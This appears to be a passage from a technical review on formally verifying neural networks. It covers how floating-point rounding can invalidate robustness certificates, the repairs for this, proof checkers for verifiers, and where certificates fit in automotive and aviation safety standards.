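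Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate proofs. In image classifiers checked by a verifier that is exact in theory, they found slightly altered images that changed the network's answer even though the verifier had ruled this out. They searched separately for each of several implementations of the same network, because each one rounds differently.

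Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the arithmetic uses a certain precision or adds numbers in a certain order. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least one network.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates caused by rounding in three ordinary image classifiers using 32-bit arithmetic. The search found them only for changes to the image of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.14 to 0.3 allowed in standard tests. At the standard sizes, the search found no false certificates for the original networks, but it refuted 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates, depending on the network, after Murray altered the weights to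 magnify rounding errors.

Rounding is probably a minor problem for a controller trained in-house and run in 32-bit arithmetic. It is more serious for networks from untrusted suppliers and for hardware with lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for changes of up to 0.009. Rounding can also matter when a network chooses between options, as the ACAS Xu networks do, because a tiny error can reverse the advice when two scores are almost equal.

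### Repairs for rounding

Outward rounding means that a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose it works in 32-bit floating point, starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 twice and then subtracts 16,777,216. It gets the interval [0, 4], which contains both possible results, 0 and 2. But if it adds the two 1s together first, it never has to round, so its interval contains only 2 and misses the 0 that another computer might produce. Szász and colleagues proved that outward rounding covers the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, but that it can fail if the network's order is unknown or varies.

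Another option is a bound that holds for every order. If a neuron adds n products wᵢxᵢ in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about

n · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this is 0.00006. A verifier can widen each neuron's bounds by this amount, and the resulting error in the command enters the closed loop as one more small disturbance.

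Murray repaired certificates based on Lipschitz constants in a similar way. In exact arithmetic, an answer can't change within a distance ε if its score leads every other score by more than Lε. The repaired check requires a lead large enough to also cover the most that rounding could shift the scores anywhere within that distance. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested.

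Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks to avoid the problem. These networks compute with integers, and integer sums are the same in any order as long as no number overflows. But Cordeiro and colleagues note that quantised networks require different verification methods.

In principle, engineers could verify the program code itself, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of the pieces and wrong verdicts for 3%, so current software verifiers are not a substitute for specialised ones.

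### Checking the verifier

A verifier can contain programming errors, as the rejected answers in VNN-COMP show, and a "proved" verdict is harder to check than a counterexample. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier directly would be nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output its proof, and a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can confirm it. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding can also affect the check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe another checker for Marabou's proofs that uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

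Engineers usually convert a trained network to another format before verifying it. If the conversion contains a mistake, for instance in how it handles the edges of an image, the proof can be valid but apply to a different function. To avoid this, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses a single definition of the network for training, running and verifying it. The proof assistant Lean checks bounds from external verifiers against this definition. The proofs don't cover the code that runs on graphics processors, which the paper lists as an assumption.

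A formally verified verifier doesn't guarantee that the deployed network is safe. The false certificates that Murray found came from a formally verified program that computes in exact arithmetic. Its results were correct for a network computed exactly, but the deployed network used rounded numbers. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory behind Murray's repair, but the program that applies the theory is unverified Python.

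### Where a proof fits into safety standards

Ghalan and colleagues discuss four standards for road vehicles. The table lists the editions they cited in September 2026, with the most plausible use of a certificate under each.

| Standard | Subject | Possible use of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from malfunctions | Proofs about conventional software around the network |
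| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned | Evidence about conditions between tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Evidence that a network has a required property |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Safety of autonomous products as a whole | Part of the safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A certificate can support one step of that argument, such as "the car stays in its lane if the sensor error is below 0.2 metres". The developer then needs separate evidence that the error stays below 0.2 metres, such as sensor measurements in all intended conditions. Ghalan and colleagues stress that a certificate can't replace the safety case. They also argue that all four standards assume a system can be broken down into separate failure modes, which is hardest for the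 networks that drive best from camera images.

European aviation rules for machine learning are still being prepared. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a new issue of its guidance in June 2026. The agency asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating domain, including robustness tests and monitoring in service, but its summary doesn't mention formal proof. It also suggests that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. By the same reasoning, verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check would be preferable.

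Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's November proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA classifies a controller that flies with little or no human supervision at a higher level. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but in late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A supplementary report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

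### Does the unmodelled part dominate the risk?

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that formal verification is a practical complement to simulation. Bounding one network in one condition took them about as long as a simulated test, but covered every strength of the disturbance at every camera position they had captured. Their highway results show less benefit. No weaker uniform fog, night or low-sun effect was worse there than the full-strength one, so testing with the disturbance at full strength would have revealed every failure that a uniform disturbance could cause. Bak and Tran provide stronger evidence that verification complements simulation, because their backward search quickly found collisions that millions of random simulations had missed.

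The opposing view is that most of the risk lies in what the model leaves out. Ghalan and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for this, and say that the main limit on formal methods is modelling the disturbance, not the mathematics. Although the fog formula that misled their network accounted for about 85% of the variation in the simulator's foggy images, a proof based on it would have been correct but of little use. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a 6% difference in image-recognition accuracy when camera noise and image processing are included, and a proof about the network alone covers neither.

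The second view is currently more convincing for driving from camera images, because nobody has a proven model of what the camera will see. The first has better support for controllers with a few measured inputs and well-understood physics. Counterexamples also depend less than proofs on a complete model. The collisions that Bak and Tran found under ideal assumptions would still have been possible if they had allowed for sensor errors and delays of any size from zero upwards, but a proof under the same assumptions could then have failed.

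A vehicle can check some of the certificate's assumptions while it drives. For example, it can compare its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and slow down if the difference exceeds D. Checking the error in its estimated position is harder because it requires an independent measurement.
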